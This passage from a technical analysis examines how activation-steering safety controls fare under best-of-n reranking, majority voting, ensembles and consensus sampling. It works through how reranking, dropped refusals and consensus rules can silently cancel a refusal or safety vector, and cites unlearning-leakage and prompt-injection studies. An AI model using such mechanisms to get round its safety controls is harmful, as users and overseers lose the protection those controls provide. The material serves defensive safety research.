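which is 1.84 for 16 candidates and 3.17 for 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound and not the exact value. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs and the reranker prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the other with probability $1/2^n$. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every individual output is very improbable, as is usual for long texts.

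This bound is weak evidence that a safety control will still work after reranking. It is the same whether the reranker prefers the behaviour or rejects it. It also measures distance from the steered model's outputs, so selection can undo the steering without exceeding the bound. With 16 candidates, the bound is a divergence of 1.84, which allows a behaviour to rise from 2% to 63%. Counting candidates gives a tighter limit. The returned output must be one of the $n$ samples, so its chance of showing the behaviour is at most $n$ times the steered model's rate, or 32% here. The exact worst case is 28%.

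*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of related distances. The strictest measures the largest increase in any output's probability, and its bound is $\log n$, so again no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely. To keep the returned rate below 2% with any reranker, a developer therefore needs a sampled rate of about 0.13% for 16 candidates and 0.03% for 64.

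### When steering makes the candidates alike

The formulas so far treat the candidates as independent samples, but steering may also change how much they vary. If 16 candidates are only four different answers in several wordings, the reranker has four choices, and the worst-case returned rate after steering is about 8% instead of 28%. A good reranker also becomes less effective, because it has fewer alternatives to an unwanted answer.

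In an extreme case, steering could make the final output worse even though it makes each sample safer. Suppose a model produces an unwanted behaviour in 20% of samples, and a reranker always picks a candidate without the behaviour if there is one. With four independent candidates, the user receives the behaviour only when all four show it, which happens 0.16% of the time. If steering lowers the sampled rate to 2% but makes all four candidates identical, the reranker has no alternative to pick, and the user receives the behaviour 2% of the time, about twelve times as often as before.

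*Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar collapse in robot control without activation steering. Some policies trained for a single task became almost deterministic, so choosing the best of many proposed actions was no better than taking the first. For those tasks, the researchers stopped training early to keep some randomness, although this could make the policy less capable.

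Whether steering reduces variety in language models is less clear. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered two OLMo-2 models towards unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated and sycophantic answers to make training data for safety classifiers. They measured variety by how much a set of answers could be compressed, since similar texts compress more. As steering strength rose, variety across the set fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. Variety within individual answers changed less.

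That evidence is indirect because each set contained answers to 100 different prompts, whereas best-of-n depends on the variety among answers to one prompt. The team also steered towards misbehaviour, and steering away from it could have a different effect. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) found the opposite when steering models to write text in languages with little training data. Steering generally increased variety when the prompt contained no examples, especially in smaller models. When the prompt included examples, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and steering deeper layers towards higher quality sometimes reduced variety.

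A refusal vector seems more likely to make the candidates less varied, since refusals tend to resemble one another. That would do no damage on harmful requests, but on borderline ones it could fill the whole set with refusals and leave the reranker no helpful answer to choose. Sampling the same prompt many times with and without the vector would show whether the vector reduces variety in a given model.

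### Rerankers that share the steered network

Many systems save memory by using one network both to write the candidates and to score them. An intervention that stays on during scoring changes the scores as well as the candidates. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this can happen in language models that grade answers from 1 to 10. They found directions in the activations for seven kinds of bias, including one caused by adding a note that most previous reviewers disliked the answer.

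Adding such a direction to the judge's activations reproduced the biased scores on unmodified answers, and subtracting it returned biased scores to near their normal level. Random vectors of the same length shifted the distribution of scores at most a tenth as much. The vector for a different kind of bias shifted it 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random one, so a vector need not match a judge's bias to affect its scores. Xu and colleagues didn't test safety vectors or use the scores to choose between candidates.

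Steering can change which candidate wins only if it shifts the candidates' scores by different amounts. Suppose an unwanted answer scores 7.4 and an honest one 7.0, and steering lowers these scores by 0.6 and 0.1. The honest answer now wins by 6.9 to 6.8. Here the vector makes the unwanted behaviour rarer and also makes the judge score it lower relative to honest answers. Steering would instead favour the unwanted answer in reranking if the judge penalised honest answers more, for instance because the vector made it mark down any answer on a sensitive topic.

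Coarse scores can also produce ties. If a strong refusal vector pushes most candidates down to the lowest grade, the system falls back on its tie-breaking rule, and best-of-16 might return the first candidate every time.

Some rerankers score candidates using the generator's own token probabilities. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) scores each candidate by how far these probabilities were, on average, from a uniform distribution, so the score is higher when the model strongly favours a few tokens at each step. If the system reuses the probabilities from generation, the steering vector directly affects the score. A vector that greatly sharpens the probabilities in refusals would raise them in the ranking, while one that flattens the probabilities would penalise the candidates it changed most.

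Switching the vector off for scoring isn't always safer. A reranker that chose the text most probable under the unsteered network would favour what the model would have written without steering. If that is the unwanted behaviour, reranking would work against the steering. A separate scorer that judges text quality avoids this problem, although it still has its own biases. These predictions follow from how the scores work, and nobody seems to have tested them with a safety vector.

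Other methods intervene on the scorer deliberately. *RankSteer* (2026) steers a language model that ranks documents by judging whether each is relevant, to improve the calibration of its judgements. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) takes average activations from a few graded examples and inserts them into selected attention heads, so that an ordinary model can produce reward scores. In *Self-Improving Model Steering* (2025), a model ranks its own answers, and the rankings train the next round of steering. If the same network generates and scores the candidates, the system has to track which intervention is active during each task, because a safety vector left on during ranking would change the scores and a scoring intervention left on during generation would change the candidates.

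### What direct tests exist

The closest published tests use steering to improve best-of-n on mathematics. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (Khanh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that parallel attempts often repeat the same error. The method generates all the attempts together. At regular intervals, it compares their activations and calculates a different steering vector for each attempt, chosen to spread the activations as far apart as possible within a fixed limit on vector length. It applies these vectors to the following tokens until the next interval. On mathematics benchmarks, this produced more varied attempts and more accurate solutions than ordinary sampling.

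Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering*, recalculate the steering vectors at every token and require them to be perpendicular to one another. Their method made outputs more varied without lowering their quality, both in writing software test cases and in scientific discovery tasks. They note that ordinary steering is designed to make runs converge, because it pushes them all in the same direction.

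These results show that changing the activations can produce a better set of candidates. They don't show what happens with a safety vector, which is the same for every candidate and is meant to remove a behaviour rather than add alternatives. Combining diversity vectors with a safety vector could even weaken the safety vector's effect, since pushing the candidates apart may push some of them back towards the unwanted behaviour. Keeping the diversity vectors perpendicular to the safety vector would be a simple precaution, though later layers could still mix their effects.

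No published study appears to have measured the effect of a safety vector under best-of-n. Many evaluations of steering don't sample. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the safety effects of steering, uses only greedy decoding. *Fusion Steering* (2025) does the same and leaves sampling to future work.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested an intervention with sampling, but with one output per prompt. It intervened at layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B to make the model ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. The intervention cut the attacks' success rate from 46.0% to 26.0% with greedy decoding, and from 52.1% to 29.8% at a temperature of 0.7. These are nearly the same proportional reduction, so randomness alone evidently didn't weaken the intervention.

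The remaining 29.8% attack success rate comes from one output per prompt, so it can't show how often attacks would succeed under best-of-n. If every prompt has a 29.8% chance of a successful attack, a reranker that favoured the attacker's instructions would almost always return a successful attack from 16 candidates. If the attack always works on 29.8% of the prompts and never on the rest, the rate would stay at 29.8%.

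### Suppressed content in repeated samples

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model by further training, has measured how models behave over many samples. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) found that models often produced knowledge when sampled that had seemed to be gone under greedy decoding. They therefore proposed statistical upper bounds on the chance that the next sample leaks such knowledge. Plain sampling has since become a standard recovery test in benchmarks such as *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026).

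In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) turned this into a measure of the worst of several answers. For each question, they drew 200 answers, scored how much each revealed, and estimated the expected highest score among $k$ of them. With a yes-or-no score, this is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers leaks. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that the corresponding measure for correct answers equals best-of-k with a perfect scorer. Leak@k is therefore the leak rate among answers returned by a reranker that always prefers a leak.

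The table shows results for a model with about a billion parameters on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. A separate model judged whether each response implied the correct answer.

| Model | One answer | Worst of 16 | Worst of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the authors, no unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the authors to be forgotten | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
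| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The other rows should be compared with the second, which shows a model that had never seen the information. That model still "leaked" it 62.2% of the time in the worst of 128 answers, probably because guesses are sometimes right and the judge is sometimes lenient. BLUR-NPO had a lower leak rate than that model at every number of samples, so its rising rate isn't evidence that knowledge survived. NPO's rate stayed higher than that model's, which is better evidence of a real leak.

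The number of samples also changed which method looked best. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in single answers, but more often in the worst of 128 answers. A developer who compared two steering vectors by their single-sample rates could likewise choose the worse one if a reranker then searched many candidates.

Leaks were concentrated in certain questions. If every question had BLUR-NPO's average rate of 10.9%, the worst of 16 answers would leak 84% of the time, but the measured rate was 37.3%. Putting an average rate into $1-(1-p)^n$ therefore overstates the average risk, and per-prompt rates are more informative. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also found that many queries have a small chance of producing a given behaviour, often below 1%, and that the queries with the largest chances often account for much of the risk.

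Leakage also depended on the sampling settings, especially top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up a share $p$ of the probability. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost constant as the number of samples grew when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1.0, but it rose when top-p was 1.0. One rare token can be enough to start a leak, because the model then assigns high probability to the rest of the answer. A low top-p excludes that token, but it also removes much of the variety that makes reranking useful.

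Scholten and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training the model to be more certain of its answers to the relevant questions. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added this to NPO, it didn't help, and the worst of 128 answers leaked 76.4% of the time. Their own method, RULE, worked much better. It samples the model repeatedly during unlearning, finds the answers that leak and adds them to the material to be forgotten. A developer could tune a steering vector in a similar way, using the unwanted outputs that still appear among many steered samples.

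These results apply only partly to steering under best-of-n. Unlearning changes the weights once, whereas a steering vector usually acts again at every token. After one bad token, the vector might still correct the rest of the answer, or the text already written might have more influence than the vector. TOFU also tests short facts that a model can guess, while a behaviour such as encouraging self-harm has no correct answer to guess.

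Above all, ordinary rerankers don't select the worst answer. Leak@k, the top row of the earlier reranker table, does, and a scorer that penalized leaks would return far fewer of them. A person who resends a request until the model gives in also selects for the worst answer. Choosing the worst of many answers also magnifies measurement errors. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, it will flag at least one output in a set of 128 harmless ones 72% of the time.

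## Self-consistency voting after steering

Self-consistency samples several answers to the same question from a language model and returns the most common one. Steering therefore changes the result only if it changes which answer is most common. Refusals need special attention because some voting code discards them before counting.

### How the vote works

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for questions with short answers, such as a number or the letter of an option:

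1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample $n$ responses with some randomness, so that the reasoning varies.
3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer with the most votes:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

The method relies on correct lines of reasoning agreeing with one another more often than faulty ones do. With 40 samples, it raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the response's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven confidence-weighted votes on eight models and five benchmarks, and none significantly improved on a plain majority. The calculations below use equal votes, but they should roughly hold for many weighted schemes.

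### Which side of one half

With two possible answers and an odd number of votes, the vote is right when more than half the samples are. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of that is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Right per sample | Right after 15 votes | Right after 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.997% | Almost 100% |
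| 65% | 88.7% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| 45% | 34.6% | 15.6% |

If steering lowers accuracy on individual samples from 90% to 65%, a majority vote over 101 samples hides the damage almost completely. A drop from 55% to 45% is less than half as large, but it changes the voted answer from usually right to usually wrong. Voting can also hide the effect of steering that works as intended. If a vector cuts a sycophantic answer from 90% of samples to 65%, users who see only the result of 101 votes will get that answer about as often as before.

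For small changes in $p$, the slope of the curve acts like a net multiplier. With $m = (n-1)/2$, it is

$$\frac{dP}{dp} = n\binom{n-1}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m$$

With 101 votes, the slope is 8.0 at $p = 50\%$ and 0.07 at 65%. With 15 votes, it is 3.1 at 50% and 1.6 at 65%, so voting with fewer samples still magnifies a change at 65%.

These formulas apply to one question at a time, and an average over many questions can be misleading. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 15% on the other half, and steering lowers these rates to 85% and 5%. Average accuracy falls from 55% to 45%, but no question's rate crosses 50%, so accuracy after 101 votes stays at 50%.

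Many real questions are far from the threshold. In *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026), 16 runs agreed unanimously on 457 of about a thousand questions. Adding 16 more samples to the 201 questions with a margin of six votes or fewer changed 33 answers, 29 of them on questions with a margin of at most two. That experiment involved no steering, but a moderate steering effect would probably also show up mainly in the close votes.

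Voting also has little effect when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting over three runs improved the results of agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) by only 0 to 2 points, because an early wrong action tended to put the whole run on a wrong path. Steering could also reduce the effect of voting if it makes the samples more alike, as Deshpande and colleagues usually found across prompts. Each question's rate would then move towards 0% or 100%, and the voted result would differ little from a single sample.

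### More than two answers

With more than two answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the probability that the more likely of two answers gets more votes approaches 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, notes that the right answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the wrong answers are diverse. The textbook's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes does not hold for questions where a wrong answer is the most probable.

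Per-sample accuracy alone can't predict how often a vote will be right, because that also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored responses, eight of them correct. A vote over nine responses drawn at random is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 incorrect responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

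A steering vector could cause such a change without altering single-sample accuracy. Suppose a model gets a question right in 30% of samples, with the errors spread evenly over seven wrong answers. A vote over 101 samples is right more than 99% of the time. If steering leaves the 30% unchanged but makes one wrong answer appear in 40% of samples, the vote is right only about 11% of the time, and a comparison of single samples before and after steering would not show the loss.

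Longer reasoning may concentrate a model's errors on the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* found this tendency in reasoning models, although they also make fewer mistakes. The evidence that it makes voting less useful was only suggestive ($p = 0.10$). Nobody seems to have checked whether a steering vector that encourages longer reasoning has the same effect.

### Discarded refusals

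A refusal usually contains no number or option letter, so the extractor finds no answer in it. If the voting code then drops the response, the remaining samples decide the result, however few they are. With a refusal rate of $r$, the system returns an answer with probability

$$1 - r^n$$

If steering makes 90% of samples refuse, the user gets an answer 10% of the time in a single-sample test. With 15 samples, the chance that all of them refuse is $0.9^{15}$, or 20.6%, so the user gets an answer 79.4% of the time. The same formula applies to a best-of-n reranker that always prefers compliance, although with voting nobody chose that preference.

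| Samples | Answered, 90% refuse, refusals dropped | Answered, 99% refuse, refusals dropped | Answered, 90% refuse, refusals share one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 0.003% |
| 40 | 99% | 33% | Almost 0 |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 64% | Almost 0 |

The last column assumes that all the remaining samples agree on one answer, which is the least favourable case for refusal. Even then, counting refusals as votes makes voting strengthen the control instead of defeating it. If refusals are dropped at 40 samples, the number used in the original experiments, voting cancels the vector's effect without producing an error. The vector works on nine samples in ten, but users still almost always get an answer.

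The returned answers are also less reliable than you would expect from a vote. With 15 samples and a 90% refusal rate, about 43% of the answers that reach the user come from the only sample that wasn't a refusal.

Counting refusals as votes can make the model refuse harmless requests more often. If the model refuses a borderline but harmless question in 55% of samples and the rest agree on an answer, a majority vote over 101 samples results in a refusal 84% of the time.

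### What voting code does with refusals

There is no standard treatment. In Scorio, a software library for combining repeated samples, the majority and weighted votes skip empty or missing entries, and the majority vote returns nothing only if all entries are empty or missing. A copy on Hugging Face of the majority function from DSPy, a framework for building language-model programs, ignores any completion whose normalised text is empty. In both cases, the 79% in the example applies if the extractor returns an empty entry for a refusal.

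A refusal with text in the answer field can still count as a vote, but DSPy's function compares normalised text, so it may count differently worded refusals as different answers. If 90% of samples are refusals split evenly among ten wordings, each wording gets 9% of the votes, and a harmful answer shared by the other 10% wins when enough samples are drawn.

The extractor can also treat a refusal as an answer. In *answer extraction*, a script on Hugging Face, one function for school mathematics takes the last number anywhere in the response, so a refusal that ends with the American crisis line's number would count as a vote for 988. If there is no number, the function returns "[invalid]". Scorio's vote would count that as an ordinary answer because it isn't empty, and all refusals without a number would share that label. The visible voting code in AReaL, a training system from inclusionAI,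 groups predictions without dropping empty ones, so blank refusals could win there as well.

Gui and colleagues used stored responses from unsteered models to measure how voting accuracy changes when invalid outputs are counted as one shared wrong answer instead of dropped. Where invalid outputs were rare, accuracy changed by at most 0.30 points. In an older collection, where 22.64% of outputs were invalid, the largest change was 49.11 points, when Vicuna-13B's accuracy at identifying which of two sentences is sarcastic fell from 68.3% to 19.2%. Many of these invalid outputs may have been formatting failures, but a vote would treat unparsable refusals the same way.

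Steering can raise the invalid rate by changing how the model formats its answers, even when the steering isn't meant to cause refusals. For one small mathematics model, a stricter extractor that accepted only a final boxed answer found no usable answer in 36.5% of responses. Voting accuracy on the same responses fell from 54.9% to 37.4%.

A simple remedy is a quorum, where the system returns an answer only when at least 8 of the 15 samples contain one. This reduces the 79% in the example to 0.003%. The agent study offers some indirect support for withholding answers. For three of four models, answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points, but those models then answered only 54% to 62% of tasks.

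For a quorum to work, the code has to distinguish refusals from other failures. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade text, records verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs separately. It also warns that providers flag refusals in different ways, so code that recognises only one provider's flag would report no refusals for the others. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports its results both with invalid outputs excluded and with them counted as failures, so readers can see whether the choice changes the results.

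### Fractional Reasoning

In *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment that combines steering with voting. They wanted to vary how thoroughly a model reasons, since some questions need more reasoning than others. To get a steering vector, they gave the model each question twice, once with an instruction to reason in detail and once with an instruction to answer directly. They took the main direction along which the activations differed, added it at strength $\alpha$ to every token's activation, and rescaled each activation to its original length.

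They sampled responses at 20 steering strengths between −0.15 and +0.15 and pooled all the responses in a single vote. The comparison vote used the same number of unsteered responses. The figures are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, MATH500 (competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Model and test | One response | Unsteered vote | Vote across 20 strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
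| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 30.0 | 39.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 74.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 74.2 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.7 | 87.9 | 93.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPQA | 33.7 | 36.9 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 87.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 41.4 | 48.5 | 52.5 |

The mixed vote was better in all eight comparisons, by 2.6 to 6.1 points. The largest gain is only about 12 of GPQA's 198 questions, and some baseline figures come from other papers, but the consistency across models and tests is good evidence of a real improvement.

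The steering strengths were centred on zero, so about half of the steered responses were pushed towards detailed reasoning and half away from it. The result therefore isn't evidence that a vote preserves the effect of a fixed vector. In such a pool, an answer's expected share of the votes is its average probability across the strengths. For example, the unsteered model might give the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45%, so it tends to lose the vote. Positive strengths might change these figures to 60% and 25%, and negative ones to 30% and 35%, with more varied errors. The right answer would then average 45% of the pool and that wrong answer 30%, so the right answer would tend to win.

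The published tables don't include a separate vote at each strength, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from more varied errors. In a second experiment, the model checked an existing solution at three strengths, and a vote over these checks decided the result. Average accuracy was 60.6% for Qwen and 48.1% for Llama, compared with 58.0% and 45.9% with a fixed instruction to check.

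Anyone using this set-up with a refusal vector would first need to check the extraction step. Liu and colleagues had the same model restate each response's final answer in a fixed format, which for GPQA had to be one of four letters. Given a refusal, the model might still supply a letter, and the refusal would then be counted as a vote for that answer.

### Work from 2026 and the gap on safety

Steering for reasoning is still being actively studied, but a 2026 experiment that votes over steered samples is hard to find. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering corrected some wrong answers and made some right ones wrong, so its method steers only when a small classifier predicts a failure. With voting, the effect of steering would depend on how many questions have their most common answer change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong,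 which can't be determined from average accuracy on single responses.

*Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) studies answer aggregation and activation steering separately. In its logic tests, Llama-2 answered "no" to every syllogism, and no steering helped. Ablating a direction for how believable a conclusion sounds raised Qwen3's accuracy to 100%, but only when the examples used to find the direction closely matched the test. Voting could not improve either result, because Llama-2 always gave the same answer and the ablated Qwen3 was already fully accurate.

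Zhu and colleagues steered parallel samples away from each other and measured their combined performance. When a small Gemma model wrote 20 software tests per program at a temperature of 0.2, steering raised the share of program lines exercised by at least one test from 1.4% to 39.0%, but lowered the share of tests with valid syntax from 95.6% to 78.9%. The gain outweighs the loss when one useful sample is enough. But voting relies on agreement between samples and may discard the invalid ones, so the same steering could make a voted answer worse.

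None of these experiments tests a safety control under voting. Fractional Reasoning, the only one that votes over steered responses, covers mathematics and science, where models have little reason to refuse. The effect of discarding refusals from a steered model has therefore been calculated rather than measured, although measurements of invalid outputs from unsteered models support the calculation. Self-consistency in its original form also needs a fixed set of answers, so the risk is greatest when a safety decision is a short answer, such as a model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a message is dangerous.

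## Ensembles and merged safety directions

An ensemble runs several language models side by side and averages their predictions to choose each token, whereas a majority vote counts finished answers. The weighted-sum rule therefore applies again. If a developer steers only one member, the result depends heavily on which quantity the ensemble averages. A similar problem arises inside a single model when developers merge safety directions for several kinds of harm into one direction.

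### Two kinds of average

Conventional ensembles average the members' next-token probabilities and sample from the result, as *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes. With $n$ equally weighted members, token $y$ gets

$$p_{\text{arith}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(y)$$

The alternative is to average log-probabilities. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which no longer sum to one and so need rescaling:

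$$p_{\text{geo}}(y) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(y)^{1/n}}{\sum_{y'} \prod_i p_i(y')^{1/n}}$$

*When to Ensemble* (2025) uses the geometric mean to make an ensemble more decisive, because this mean strongly penalises any token to which even one model assigns a low probability.

Suppose three models choose between two tokens, one of them unwanted. Each model gives the unwanted token a probability of 0.60, and steering one model lowers its probability to 0.03. Averaging the three probabilities gives $(0.60 + 0.60 + 0.03)/3 = 0.41$. With a geometric mean instead, the unwanted token scores $\sqrt[3]{0.60 \times 0.60 \times 0.03} = 0.221$ and the other token scores $\sqrt[3]{0.40 \times 0.40 \times 0.97} = 0.537$. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 gives the unwanted token a probability of $0.221/(0.221+0.537)$, or about 0.29.

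Arithmetic and geometric averaging both have a net multiplier of one third, but arithmetic averaging applies it to probabilities and geometric averaging applies it to differences between logits. Steering one model lowered its probability for the unwanted token by 0.57, which lowers the arithmetic average by 0.19. It also lowered the gap between the two tokens' logits in that model by 3.88, which lowers the gap in the geometric average by 1.29.

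### The floor and the veto

A probability can't fall below zero, whereas a logit can fall without limit. The two rules therefore respond very differently to stronger steering.

| Unwanted token in the steered model | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (no steering) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

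When the ensemble averages probabilities, the two unsteered models contribute 0.40 whatever the steered model does, so the average cannot fall below that. When the steered model's probability is 0.03, the average is within 0.01 of this minimum. Lowering the minimum requires giving the steered model more weight or steering the other models too, each with a vector made for its own activations.

When the ensemble averages log-probabilities, a near-zero probability in one member acts as a veto. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the exact case, where a zero from any member with positive weight makes the combined probability zero. Steering alone never produces an exact zero, and getting close requires strong steering. To lower the ensemble's probability of the unwanted token to 0.03, the steered model's logit gap has to fall three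 times as far as before, which lowers the token's probability in that model to about 0.00001. Filtering out the steered model's unlikely tokens before averaging would make their combined probability exactly zero.

Unsteered members have a veto as well. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster who puts an outcome at 0.001 and another who puts it at 0.5. Averaging their log-odds gives about 0.03, close to the more extreme forecast. Now suppose the unsteered models in the ensemble are almost certain of the unwanted token, at 0.999 each. They then give the safe token only 0.001, and this near-veto overrides the steered model:

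| Rule | Unsteered models at 0.60 | Unsteered models at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Average of log-probabilities | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The geometric mean preserves the effect of steering better than the arithmetic mean when the unsteered models are undecided, but worse when they are confident. A refusal vector therefore has less effect under the geometric mean if the other members hardly ever refuse.

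The minimum rule in the last row gives each token the lowest probability that any member assigns to it. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use it to combine models fine-tuned on data from different suppliers, in case one supplier's data causes harmful behaviour. They show that arithmetic and geometric averaging only weaken the effect of such data. If one of two models makes a token nine times as likely, the arithmetic mean makes it five times as likely and the geometric mean at least three times. Their consensus rules reduced unsafe medical advice while preserving accuracy at recognising what users want.

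One of those rules would erase a safety control in a single member. It compares each member with their shared base model and keeps a change in a token's probability only if all members moved it in the same direction. In the three-model example, the steered model lowers the unwanted token's probability from 0.60 to 0.03 and the other two don't change it, so the rule restores 0.60. The rule cancels the control silently and by design, because it treats a safety vector in one member the same as poisoned data in one member.

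All these figures follow from the formulas. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules experimentally, but without steering and on tasks such as database queries and school mathematics. Rules that favor outputs the models agree on, such as the minimum and the product (which corresponds to the geometric mean), gave more correct answers than averaging probabilities did.

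Chan and colleagues also show that combining models token by token differs from combining their probabilities for whole texts. They gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for continuations that suited both. The token-by-token product gave high scores to bland continuations such as "a great guy", since each word was acceptable in both contexts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.09 with those from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, compared with 0.96 for the product of whole-text probabilities.

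This difference affects when a safety veto takes effect. A steered model may assign fairly high probability to the harmless first words of a harmful answer, so a token-by-token veto comes only when the harm begins. By then, the text already written may have made the harmful continuation very likely under the other members. A product over whole texts would include the low probability that the steered model gives the complete answer. Averaging probabilities over whole texts still leaves the floor, because the harmful rate is then exactly the average of the members' rates. For example, rates of 30%, 30% and 0% give 20%.

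### Consensus sampling

Some designs use agreement between models as the safety control itself. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm works on complete responses:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and sample a response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to this response.
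3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$.
4. After a rejection, start again. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

A response that only one model finds likely almost always fails the third step. In any one round, the chance of returning a particular response equals the average of its $s$ lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the $s$ safest models. Adding up the rounds gives the guarantee. For any set of unsafe responses,

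$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le R\,\bar{r}_s$$

where $P(\text{unsafe})$ is the chance that the system returns one of them and $\bar{r}_s$ is the average rate at which the $s$ safest models produce them. Nobody has to define or recognise an unsafe response for this to hold. That is useful against hidden messages and planted security flaws, which inspection of the output may be unable to find.

The three-model example can be treated as a choice between two one-word responses, with only the steered model assumed safe ($s = 1$). In a single round, the system returns the unwanted word 3% of the time and the other word 40% of the time, and abstains the remaining 57%. With five rounds, it abstains 6% of the time and returns the unwanted word 6.6% of the time, below the guaranteed limit of 15%. More rounds never raise the rate of the unwanted word above 7%, whereas averaging the models' probabilities gives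 a rate of 41%.

This protection depends on steering the model when it scores other models' responses as well as when it writes its own. If the code switches the vector off for scoring, all three models give the unwanted word a probability of 0.60, so their scores agree perfectly and the algorithm accepts the first response every time. The unwanted word then appears 41% of the time, as it would without consensus sampling.

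The guarantee limits unsafe responses but doesn't ensure useful ones. Over $R$ rounds, the system abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is the chance of accepting a response in one round. $Z$ depends on how much the models' predictions overlap. If two of three models are safe and their predictions overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 12% for 20. Going from 10 rounds to 20 also doubles the permitted risk.

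Kalai and colleagues warn that ordinary language models may overlap very little on long texts, because small differences in style accumulate. Overlap is more likely for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers. A refusal vector could reduce overlap further, since a steered model that refuses a borderline request and unsteered models that answer it have few responses in common. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so risk accumulates over repeated requests, and it offers little protection if one jailbreak works on all the models.

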